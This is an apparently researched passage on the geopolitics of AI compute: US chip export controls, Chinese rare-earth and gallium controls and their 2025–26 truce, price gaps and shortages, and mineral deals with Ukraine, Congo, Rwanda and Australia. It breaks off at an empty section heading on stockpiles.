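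In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China's plentiful electricity can make up for the inefficiency of its chips but not for the shortage of them. Comparing only two sites makes a country that spreads its chips over many places look weaker than it is.

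### Does shortage at home send projects abroad?

The largest site in Epoch AI's comparison is in the United States, where data centres queue for grid connections. Its builder, xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines nearby to avoid waiting for the local utility to supply all its power. In *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home*, Lipstein and Kneese (2026) describe this as a common way round the queue. They also point out that a developer who meets local resistance can try another place, which a mining company cannot do.

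The ease of moving data centres mostly seems to benefit other parts of the same country. Meta chose rural Louisiana for its biggest AI campus, and the utility there agreed to build new gas plants to supply it. The IEA expected the United States to account for nearly half of the world's growth in data-centre electricity use between 2024 and 2030, which suggests that data centres are not generally moving abroad.

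Power shortages hurt the companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. A foreign site with a connection ready then becomes valuable, since idle chips cost far more than electricity. But the clearest withdrawal in the three cases, Meta's from Zeewolde, followed a political fight over land as well as power, and Irish data centres kept growing under the restrictions. Gulf governments offer investment along with electricity, so a decision to build there is, on its own, weak evidence about the American grid.

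## Chip controls and mineral controls, 2022–2026

China's AI companies have too few chips to use all the electricity available in the country, partly because the United States has limited which chips they can buy since October 2022. In 2023 China began restricting exports of metals needed to make chips, magnets and weapons. By late 2025 each government was claiming authority over goods that companies in other countries make and sell to each other.

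### From chips to gallium

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, the card that Falk and colleagues took apart, and its successor, the H100. It also covered machines for making advanced chips in China, including logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. Smaller nanometre numbers indicate newer, denser chips.

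Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a check at American ports would miss most of them. BIS therefore relied on its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American software or machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does.

Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links between chips, and BIS blocked those a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China, then allowed sales again within months. It also refused to enforce a Biden-era plan for licensing AI chips worldwide.

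China started with gallium and germanium, two metals it almost monopolises. From 1 August 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell either metal to any country. The commerce ministry had announced this in early July, days after the Netherlands published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines. Exports of both metals stopped in August while companies waited for their licences.

On 2 December 2024 BIS added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist and restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. China replied the next day with controls aimed only at the United States. The first clause of its notice bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second banned almost all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond to the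 United States, and tightened checks on graphite. The truce of 2025 suspended the second clause but left the first in force.

### Seven rare earths, then goods made abroad

In February 2025 China added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium to its licensing list. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Magnets that contain them also need a licence. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main metals in strong magnets, are not on the list, but magnets in motors that run hot usually need some dysprosium or terbium to keep their strength.

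China exempts electronic components and products that already contain the magnets from export licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A finished disk drive or cooling fan from a Chinese factory probably qualifies, but a loose magnet for a fan factory in Thailand doesn't. Server makers that buy finished parts from China therefore had some protection. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to move to China, as cheap domestic metal did in the 2000s.

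On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China published six notices. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the notices covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. The notice that most alarmed foreign companies covered goods made outside China.

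### What Notice 61 would have required

China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit for certain sales between two countries outside China. A Japanese company shipping magnets to Germany, for example, might have had to apply to Beijing.

The permit requirement covered magnets, parts containing those magnets, and sputtering targets. A sputtering target is a piece of metal that a chipmaking machine hits with ions, knocking loose atoms that settle on the silicon wafer as a thin film. A foreign-made item on the list needed a permit if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Only the seven metals from April's list, and some of their alloys and oxides, counted towards the 0.1%.

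A $50 cooling fan with a 40 g magnet that is 2% dysprosium would contain 0.8 g of the metal. At $300 a kilogram, that is worth 24 cents, or about 0.5% of the fan's value, so the fan would need a permit. A $3 million rack of AI servers with a hundred of these fans would contain $24 of dysprosium, or 0.0008% of the rack's value. The threshold covered cheap parts but would have exempted most of the expensive machines built from them, though a permit refused for the fans could still delay the rack.

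American law has a similar test, but it usually applies only when controlled American content exceeds 25% of a foreign product's value. Notice 61 also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, a clause the law firm Jones Day compares to the American foreign direct product rule. The firm's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes the package as China's first such controls on foreign-made rare earth goods.

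Under the notice, MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications to supply foreign military users, weapons programmes, and companies on its own blacklists or their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when the goods were for developing or producing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same applied to goods for the machines, test equipment and materials used to make such chips, and for research on AI "with potential military uses".

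All leading AI processors are made on processes well below 14 nanometres, so the chip clause would have covered the factories that make them and those factories' suppliers. It let officials approve one shipment and delay the next, which is more useful in a negotiation than a ban. The notice did not mention civilian AI or data centres.

### What the truce suspended

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. On 7 November, China suspended all six October notices until 10 November 2026 through MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). The clauses on foreign-made goods had been due to start on 1 December 2025, so they did not take effect. In return, the United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies for a year.

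The truce has two expiry dates because China made a separate decision about the December 2024 notice. It suspended the clause banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States from 9 November 2025 until 27 November 2026.

The ministry then extended both pauses by two months. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October notices to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, a week after another Trump–Xi summit, it extended the other pause to 27 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) first describes this extension as running "through 2027" but later gives the correct date. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms the 27 January date and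 adds that the ban on exports to American military users remained in place throughout.

| In force from | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines sold to China | in force, with many changes |
| August 2023 | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | in force |
| December 2024 | Chinese ban on dual-use goods for US military users | in force |
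| December 2024 | Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | in force |
| October 2025 | Six Chinese notices, including Notice 61 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Chinese ban on dual-use goods for Japanese military users | in force |
| November 2026 | US licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | in force |

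The truce left most of the controls in place. An American company can buy gallium again, but the Chinese exporter still needs a licence under the 2023 rule. The licence requirements for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium never lapsed, and the worst shortages have been of these metals.

China sent the United States about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July, according to 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Some Chinese suppliers hesitated to ship even with a licence because they feared a customer would pass the goods to a banned user. When American officials raised rare earths in a call on 6 November, the Chinese side changed the subject to American restrictions.

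### Pressure on Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces might respond if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any other use that might strengthen Japan's military. The ban had no transition period, as Crowell & Moring's *China announces new export controls targeting Japan* (2026) points out. It also applies to companies in third countries that pass Chinese goods on to Japan.

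On 24 February China banned sales of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list. Officials reviewing a licence application for a sale to an organisation on the watch list face no deadline, according to MOFCOM, so they can delay the sale without refusing it. Another round in late June brought the number of banned organisations to 40.

The formal ban covers military uses, but shipments to civilian companies collapsed as well. Chinese customs recorded no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan in the first five months of 2026, and exports of some forms of tungsten fell to zero. Japanese figures cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) suggest that a little Chinese dysprosium arrived in March or April. The figures may differ because the two countries classify compounds differently. In the first nine months of the year,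 China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025.

China's germanium exports to Japan had barely changed by July, while exports of some gallium products stopped from January to April, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. China's exports of rare earth magnets to Japan were 17% lower in August than a year earlier, after a 52% drop in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

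The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes the curbs as milder than those of 2010 and apparently designed to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. They are narrower, since light rare earths still flow, but they have lasted much longer than the 2010 curbs, which ended after a few weeks. In both cases, China used minerals to apply pressure in a territorial dispute. Takaichi had not retracted her remarks when the article appeared in June.

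### Chips in other people's data centres

The American chip rules left a gap for data centres outside China. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent thousands of them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The chips never entered China, so nobody needed a licence to export them there. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese customers this kind of access.

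BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

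"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's score is the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each figure it handles. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The limit is therefore about 2,400 A100s or 760 of the newer H100s, a small fraction of the chips at a modern AI campus. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing over several of them.

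Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. It formally cancels most of the Biden administration's worldwide plan.

The American rule, which is in force, gives Washington a legal power close to a control right over foreign data centres it does not own. Notice 61 would have given Beijing a similar power over foreign magnet factories, but it is not in force. A government hosting a data centre, such as Malaysia's or Brazil's, now has to consider whether it will lose its supply of chips because of who the site's customers are.

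### The reasons each government gives

American officials justified the 2022 controls by citing the risk that China would use advanced chips for weapons design and military AI. Morrison Foerster describes a broader goal of limiting the computing power Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models, both civilian and military. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits.

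China's foreign ministry called that rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing defends its own controls in much the same terms as Washington does. In SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, the commerce ministry argues that rare earths have military uses and that controlling them is common international practice. It said Notice 61 was meant to safeguard national security and interests. Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) reports that the ministry justifies the measures against Japan as a way to prevent "remilitarization" and a Japanese nuclear weapon.

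Both sets of reasons are probably partly sincere, because gallium is used in military radar and AI has military uses. But the timing of the Chinese measures points to retaliation. The gallium licences, the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 notices all came within days of new Western restrictions on technology exports. The April 2025 licences followed tariffs, and the Japanese measures followed a remark about Taiwan. AI is therefore one cause of this conflict, since the American chip controls are largely about AI, but it played little part in the April licences, which caused the first serious shortages, or in the pressure on Japan.

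### What the controls have cost

The IEA's 2026 outlook reports that the April 2025 licences forced some carmakers to run plants below capacity or halt them temporarily. The number of mineral trade categories under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023. If China fully enforced the October 2025 notices, about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk, mainly cars, electronics, defence equipment and energy technology. A complete halt in battery-grade graphite would threaten another $300 billion.

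The $6.5 trillion figure is the value of goods whose makers depend on rare earths, so it is an upper limit on the damage and well above any likely loss. Losses would reach that level only if no company had stocks, substitutes or a licence. Chinese officials would have approved many of the applications under Notice 61, and China would have lost customers in every major economy if they had refused them all.

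Prices give a better idea of the existing shortage. Without controls, traders would buy gallium in China and sell it in Europe until the prices nearly matched. The gap between the two prices shows how hard it is to export the metal legally.

| Material | Price in Europe compared with China, April 2026 (IEA) | Price abroad compared with China, November 2026 (Bloomberg, cited by 王) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | about 5 times | 12 times |
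| Dysprosium | about 5 times | about 20 times |
| Terbium | about 5 times | about 8 times |
| Germanium | almost 3 times | not given |
| Yttrium oxide | not given | about 125 times |

The gaps clearly grew while the truce was in force, although the two columns may not use exactly the same prices. In November, yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. Buyers could not always find any, even at the European price.

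There is little documented harm to the companies that make chips and servers. The most direct case is in South Korea, where a shortage of germanium parts has disrupted production at makers of laser equipment for chip factories, according to *중 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Electronic Times. Germanium lets infrared light through, so it makes good lenses for some lasers.

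Yttrium is the other weak point. Chip factories etch patterns into silicon with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that also eats away at the inside of the machine. Loose particles ruin chips, so manufacturers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide. In February 2026 two coating companies in North America said they had paused some production for lack of yttrium. In October, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026), Japanese officials and traders warned that chip, car and defence production could be disrupted within months. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied that supplies were about to run out.

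The damage so far seems to be one or two steps up the supply chain from the chip factories. Kioxia, a large Japanese maker of memory chips, said in November that its production was unaffected. A coating company that cannot supply every customer will probably serve chip and engine makers first, as one of the North American companies did. Late delivery of a chipmaking machine also affects next year's chips more than this year's. Shortages of power and chips have slowed AI data centres far more than any metal shortage has.

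The controls have also hurt China's chip industry. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. It planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell it back to Chinese makers of chip equipment. By August it had no yttrium to spare for those customers.

### Why a tiny market gives so much leverage

Leverage comes from the difference between what the seller gives up and what the buyer loses. The IEA's estimate of the effect of higher rare earth prices on the cost of a car implies that the metals account for about 0.05% of that cost, or $20 in a $40,000 car. If the carmaker cannot finish the car without them and loses $10,000 in profit and fixed costs, it loses 500 times what the seller gave up.

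Yttrium is an even more extreme case. At the Chinese price of November 2026, the 887 tonnes that Japan bought from China in the first nine months of 2025 would be worth about $8 million, so China could stop nearly all of this trade at negligible loss. Cutting off copper would put sales worth billions at risk, and many other countries sell copper.

The small size of the market also explains why buyers have almost no other suppliers. Before the controls, a company that built a plant to separate yttrium would have competed for a few million dollars a year against Chinese producers with lower costs, so nobody had a commercial reason to build one. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Even ore from Myanmar goes to China for processing.

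Buyers could have stockpiled cheaply in advance. Japan imports roughly 1,200 tonnes of yttrium a year from China, which costs about $11 million at the Chinese price and about $1.4 billion at the European price. But a purchasing manager who stockpiled in 2024 would have had little to show for it and would have looked less efficient than a competitor who didn't.

### Why the leverage wears off

The pressure is greatest soon after a cut-off, before buyers have adjusted. For example, a company might use 10 tonnes of a metal a month and have 40 tonnes in stock. If it loses 90% of its supply, it is short by 9 tonnes a month and runs out after about four and a half months. If it redesigns its products to need 30% less, the shortfall drops to 6 tonnes and the stock lasts almost seven months. If it also finds 3 tonnes a month in another country, the stock lasts more than thirteen months. The company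 could then last until a new refinery opened after a year, whereas with the stock alone it would have run out more than seven months before the opening.

Stockpiles are helping Japan for now, though the government does not publish the size of its reserve. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) found signs in company filings by July that shortages were reaching the wider economy. Several governments are building larger stockpiles, which will make the next cut-off less effective.

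Substitution has gone furthest with tungsten. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70% of its tungsten from scrap and aims for 100% by 2030. Replacing dysprosium is harder. Grain boundary diffusion improves magnet performance, but according to the IEA, patents cover much of the process and only one company outside China sells the equipment.

Importing through third countries is the quickest way around an export control. After China banned antimony sales to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped. Price gaps now create a strong incentive to smuggle some metals. A 20 kg bag of yttrium oxide costs $183 in China and sells for about $23,000 in Europe. In May 2026, Chinese authorities detained two employees of Japan's Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare earth products out of the country.

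Some Chinese rare earths may also be rerouted through third countries. China's exports of rare earths and related products to the Netherlands, a major entry point for Europe, rose 121% in June 2026 from a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). Exports to the United States fell 49% and those to Japan 44%. But some of the Dutch increase may be European demand recovering after the first months of licensing, so the figures don't prove that the metal went on to other countries. China's re-export rules for Japan are meant to stop such rerouting, as the American rule of November 2026 is for chips.

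New refineries take the longest. Sojitz began importing dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant in October 2025, fourteen years after it first invested. It does not expect more medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, from the plant before the second half of 2027, and Lynas plans to produce yttrium in 2028. In November 2026, USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado.

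A gap of about two years is painful but temporary, so seizing territory should look less tempting than it did to Japan's leaders in 1941. Several countries are already building the missing plants, and the embargo has been partial.

China can also slow the loss of its leverage by relaxing the controls. A refinery that looks profitable when yttrium costs $1.15 million a tonne would fail, much as Molycorp did after 2011, if China resumed full exports and the price fell back towards $9,000. Pauses of two months at a time make the future price almost impossible to predict. Before they build, investors who depend on that price will want a government to guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the metal.

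## Mineral deals and armed conflict in supplier countries, 2024–2026

The refineries that governments want to build outside China will need ore, and some of the best ore lies on land armies are fighting over. Rebels hold Congo's richest tantalum mines and Myanmar's main rare earth mines, and Ukraine has undeveloped deposits close to the front. Between April and December 2025, the United States signed mineral agreements with Ukraine, Australia, Congo and Rwanda. Ukraine and Congo hoped theirs would bring protection as well as money.

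### Tantalum from eastern Congo

Tantalum is used in capacitors, which steady the voltage on circuit boards, and in aircraft engines and gas turbines. Traders call its central African ore coltan. The hand-dug mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. Congo and Rwanda together produced around 60% of it in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025).

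M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda's army supports, has held Rubaya since April 2024. UN experts estimated that 14,000 to 18,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo in late 2025, Newsday reported. Rwanda denies that its soldiers are there and has long said it is defending itself against the FDLR, a Hutu armed group that includes men who took part in the 1994 genocide. Congo and the United States call this a pretext for gaining access to the minerals.

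The order of events suggests that minerals did not start this round of the war. M23 showed little interest in them at first, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). Fighting intensified around 2022, and M23 took the roads around Rubaya only in late 2023. Since then, coltan has become one of its main sources of income, possibly the largest. Armed groups relied on income from coltan long before M23, including in the wars of 1996–97 and 1998–2003, according to IPIS's *The rising spotlight on coltan*.

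The UN estimates that M23 earns at least $800,000 a month by taxing coltan from Rubaya, in eastern Congo. That is about $9.6 million a year, or less than $700 for each Rwandan soldier in Congo, so the tax cannot pay for the whole campaign. Rwanda earns more from reselling the ore. Its coltan exports grew more than 2.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, and coltan is now its largest export after gold. Minerals are probably a better explanation of why M23 and Rwanda stay than of why they came.

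Rubaya also lacks most of the obstacles that, according to Meierding, make oil fields unattractive to seize. Miners dig with shovels and don't need foreign engineers, motorbikes can carry the ore, and the border is about 60 km away. Traders pay M23 $4 a kilo and the Rwandan government $3, and show the receipt at roadblocks. In Kigali, exporters mix the ore with Rwandan coltan. Several traders told Global Witness that the bags then get tags from ITSCI, a scheme meant to certify minerals as conflict-free. Smelters in China and Kazakhstan turn the ore into tantalum for capacitor makers.

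Global Witness concluded that tantalum from coltan smuggled out of the DRC through Rwanda may have reached Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Toyota and others. It relied partly on interviews with smugglers, who could have reasons to mislead, but it also saw a laboratory sample with more than 41% tantalum, far above the usual grade of Rwandan ore. By its count, seven buyers took 79% of Rwanda's coltan, led by Minterra with 28%, according to IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda*. Global Witness does not allege that the buyers knew where the coltan came from.

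ITSCI answers that the tantalum exports it recorded in Rwanda fell 13% in 2025 while the official total rose 9%, so the extra ore must have gone through other channels. This is a fair defence for 2025 but not for 2024, when tagged exports grew almost exactly as much as the country's total.

Miners suffer most of the harm. Amnesty International interviewed 26 people and documented the deaths of 18 miners, ten of them allegedly beaten to death, at Rubaya and at a gold mine further south (Boechat 2026, *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo*). A landslide and a collapse at Rubaya in early 2026 each killed about 200 people.

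AI's part in these deals and conflicts looks small. Phones, laptops and cars have contained tantalum capacitors for decades, and M23 was already advancing before ChatGPT appeared. AI servers and the gas turbines that data-centre developers are ordering add to tantalum demand, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### Heavy rare earths from Kachin State

The mines in northern Myanmar matter more to the mineral controls of 2025 and 2026 because they supply much of the dysprosium and terbium that China refines. Estimates of their share differ with the metals and years covered. *Myanmar rebels disrupt China rare earth trade, sparking regional scramble* (Ghoshal, McPherson and colleagues) puts the captured sites' share of the world's heavy rare earths at roughly half. Shanan Foundation's *Fractured Authority and Resource Politics in Myanmar* (2025) puts Kachin's share of dysprosium and terbium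 at 60%. According to IEA data cited by S&P Global, Myanmar and China together mine about 83% of the heavy rare earths used in magnets.

Mining moved to Kachin largely because China tightened its environmental rules from about 2010 and many investors crossed the border to similar clays, Frontier Myanmar reports. After the military coup of 2021 the business grew quickly under militias allied with the army. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army captured the mining belt around Pangwa. Its parent body, the Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), has fought for Kachin autonomy since the early 1960s and now collects the revenue.

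China temporarily closed its border to rare earth ore from Myanmar. Its imports of rare earth compounds from the country fell to 311 tonnes in February 2025, 89% below a year earlier. China soon relented because it needed the ore, according to Crisis Group. Chinese officials told the Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO) to stop attacking the town of Bhamo or lose its cross-border trade, according to Army Technology's account of a July 2025 Reuters report.

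The KIO has no other large customer because China has nearly all the plants that can separate these metals, but China cannot easily replace Kachin's clays either. Beijing's ability to press Japan and the United States with dysprosium licences therefore depends partly on a rebel army it does not control.

The KIO has since acted somewhat like a mining regulator. Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners* describes rules on restoring land and protecting workers, though such rules are much harder to enforce than to issue. Myanmar's rare-earth output fell from 27,000 tonnes in 2024 to 22,000 in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures quoted in Asialink's *Myanmar*.

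In Myanmar, too, the spread of rare earth mining is more a result of war than a cause of it. *How war in Myanmar is driving a deadly rare earth mining boom* (Fishbein and Naw, 2026) traces the industry's growth to decades of conflict. But the mines now affect where people fight. The Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO) says the army's 2026 offensive aims to retake them, according to Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta's 100-day military initiative*. Mining has also spread to land held by another armed group, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, according to the Stimson Center's *Rare Earth Mining in Myanmar Expands to TNLA-Held Territory* (2026).

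AI's role is again small, because electric cars and wind turbines use most of the dysprosium and terbium, and their makers were buying these metals before AI servers became a large business.

### Ukraine's deposits near the front

Ukraine differs from the other two countries because it has never mined lithium or rare earths commercially. It does produce titanium ore, graphite and manganese. Many claims about its rare earths are based on Soviet surveys, and nobody knows whether mining them would be profitable.

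Russia holds some of Ukraine's mineral deposits. It occupied the Novopoltavske rare earth and phosphate site in the south in 2022 and captured the Shevchenkivske lithium deposit in Donetsk in June 2025. Ukraine still holds the Dobra lithium deposit in the centre of the country. In January 2026 it chose a consortium to develop Dobra that includes TechMet, a company part-owned by the US government's development lender.

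Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not look like a war for minerals, since Russia already had large deposits of most of the same materials and pays for the war mainly with oil and gas. AI's role is even smaller. The clearest link to chips is neon, which chip factories use in lasers. Before 2022, two Ukrainian companies purified about half the world's chip-grade neon. One of them was in Mariupol, which Russia besieged and took. Chipmakers drew on stocks and found other suppliers.

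### Minerals in return for protection

The governments of Ukraine and Congo were bargaining from weakness, but the idea of trading on their minerals came partly from them. President Volodymyr Zelensky included Ukraine's minerals in the "victory plan" that he took to Western capitals in autumn 2024. President Félix Tshisekedi offered Washington access to Congo's minerals in early 2025, as M23 was taking the cities of Goma and Bukavu.

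The American–Ukrainian agreement of 30 April 2025 created an investment fund that the two governments run jointly. Ukraine contributes half of the state's income from new licences for 57 materials, including oil and gas, and keeps ownership of its underground resources. Existing mines and wells are exempt. When Ukraine issues a new licence, the United States can negotiate purchases on market terms. A new mine that sold $200 million of lithium a year and paid a 10% royalty would add $10 million a year to the fund, so the fund will probably stay small for years.

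Washington dropped its demand that Ukraine repay past aid, which Trump had put at $500 billion. Ukraine did not get a security guarantee, though new American military aid can count as a contribution to the fund. Supporters of the deal hoped that American investors would make Washington less willing to abandon Ukraine.

Congo gave more in its agreement of 4 December 2025, which requires it to draw up a Strategic Asset Reserve, a list of deposits and exploration areas. US investors have a right of first offer, so Congo must hear their proposals before it looks elsewhere. Once a US company makes a proposal, the two sides have nine months to negotiate. If they fail to agree, Congo must turn to "aligned persons", according to the IEA's *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement* (2026). That term presumably excludes Chinese companies.

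US buyers also get first offer on minerals marketed for export, and American investors in listed projects get favourable tax treatment in some areas. Public Citizen objects that American investors rank ahead even of Congolese ones. Five officials from each country oversee the list of projects, which gives Washington some of the influence it would have with a control right, although the deal is otherwise about access. The US and Congolese governments want half of Congo's copper exports to leave by the railway to Lobito, in Angola, within five years.

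The US security commitments to Congo are vaguer. Washington pledged to support security reforms and the protection of infrastructure, UG Diplomat reports, and signed a separate security memorandum that neither government has published. The Egmont Institute argues that Tshisekedi accepted such one-sided terms because the United States may be the only country able to make Rwanda withdraw from Congo.

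| Agreement | What the United States gets | What the partner gets | Security promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, April 2025 | Joint control of a fund financed by new licences, and a chance to buy the output | Investment, and no debt for past aid | No guarantee |
| Australia, October 2025 | Metal from jointly financed mines and plants | At least $1 billion of American finance | Nothing new, though the two are treaty allies |
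| Congo, December 2025 | First offer on listed deposits and on exports | Investment and help with the Lobito railway | General support, plus an unpublished memorandum |
| Rwanda, December 2025 | A framework for cooperation on mining and processing | Cooperation on energy and trade | None in the mineral deal |

The Congo–Rwanda peace agreement, which the United States mediated, requires Congo to neutralise the FDLR militia and Rwanda to withdraw its forces, but each is waiting for the other to go first. Rwanda missed a mid-July deadline for withdrawal. The M23 rebel group is not a party to the agreement. A monitoring group judged that the two countries had carried out 33.3% of the agreement by the end of October 2026, down from 35% in July, according to allAfrica's *Bilan mitigé des accords de Washington, un an après leur signature* (2026).

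Washington has imposed five rounds of sanctions, including some on the Rwandan army, and M23 left the city of Uvira in January after holding it for a few weeks. But the mining deals have moved faster. allAfrica's *Un an après sa ratification, où en est l'accord de paix* (2026) reports that the Swiss trader Mercuria said it had delivered 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper to the American reserve. That is about 2% of the copper the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030. The American company Virtus Minerals has taken over Chemaf, a Congolese copper and cobalt producer, in the first purchase of working mines under the partnership.

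Congo also put Rubaya on the list, although M23 holds it. Kasongo and Adombila (2026) saw a government document estimating that the mine needs $50–150 million to reach commercial output (*Congo offers tantalum deposit under M23 control to US in minerals pact*). An M23 official told them that Congo was trying to draw the United States into retaking the area by force and that M23's aim "is not the mines". A State Department official later said that several companies were interested in Rubaya, but that any investment there had to advance alongside the peace process (The Citizen, *US companies eye Congo mining assets, including Rubaya*).

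The Australian deal of 20 October 2025 involved no war and looks by far the most likely to produce metal. Each government said it would put at least $1 billion into mines and plants within six months, and they agreed to work on minimum prices. One project would recover up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year, perhaps a tenth of world output, from an alumina refinery in Western Australia. Sojitz, the Japanese trading house that backed Lynas, is a partner. Data centres account for a larger share of demand for gallium than for any other metal, so AI is more plausibly a reason for this project than for anything in Congo or Ukraine.

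### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group whose stated purpose is to secure the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said its founding declaration reflects the idea that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it".

Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the signatories of 12 December as the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as members. India joined on 20 February 2026 and the Philippines on 16 April. Digital Policy Alert records that ten more countries signed on 25 June, and the European Commission signed for the EU the same day.

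Members commit to cooperate on supply chains and investment, but the declaration does not bind them to buy, sell or defend anything. The United States has attached little money to it so far. At the June summit Helberg announced $50 million for PaxPass, an application meant to speed up shipments of goods for AI, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

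The Philippines has set aside 16.2 km² at New Clark City, north of Manila, for an "Economic Security Zone", Pax Silica's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. The Philippines willingly offered the land, which is about a quarter the size of Manhattan. In June the United States and Kazakhstan announced plans for a second zone, to protect mineral supplies. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* argues that the Philippine zone made joining worthwhile for Manila, while most of Southeast Asia can get investment and market access through bilateral deals without openly siding with Washington.

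### Stockpiles and the cost of a second supply chain

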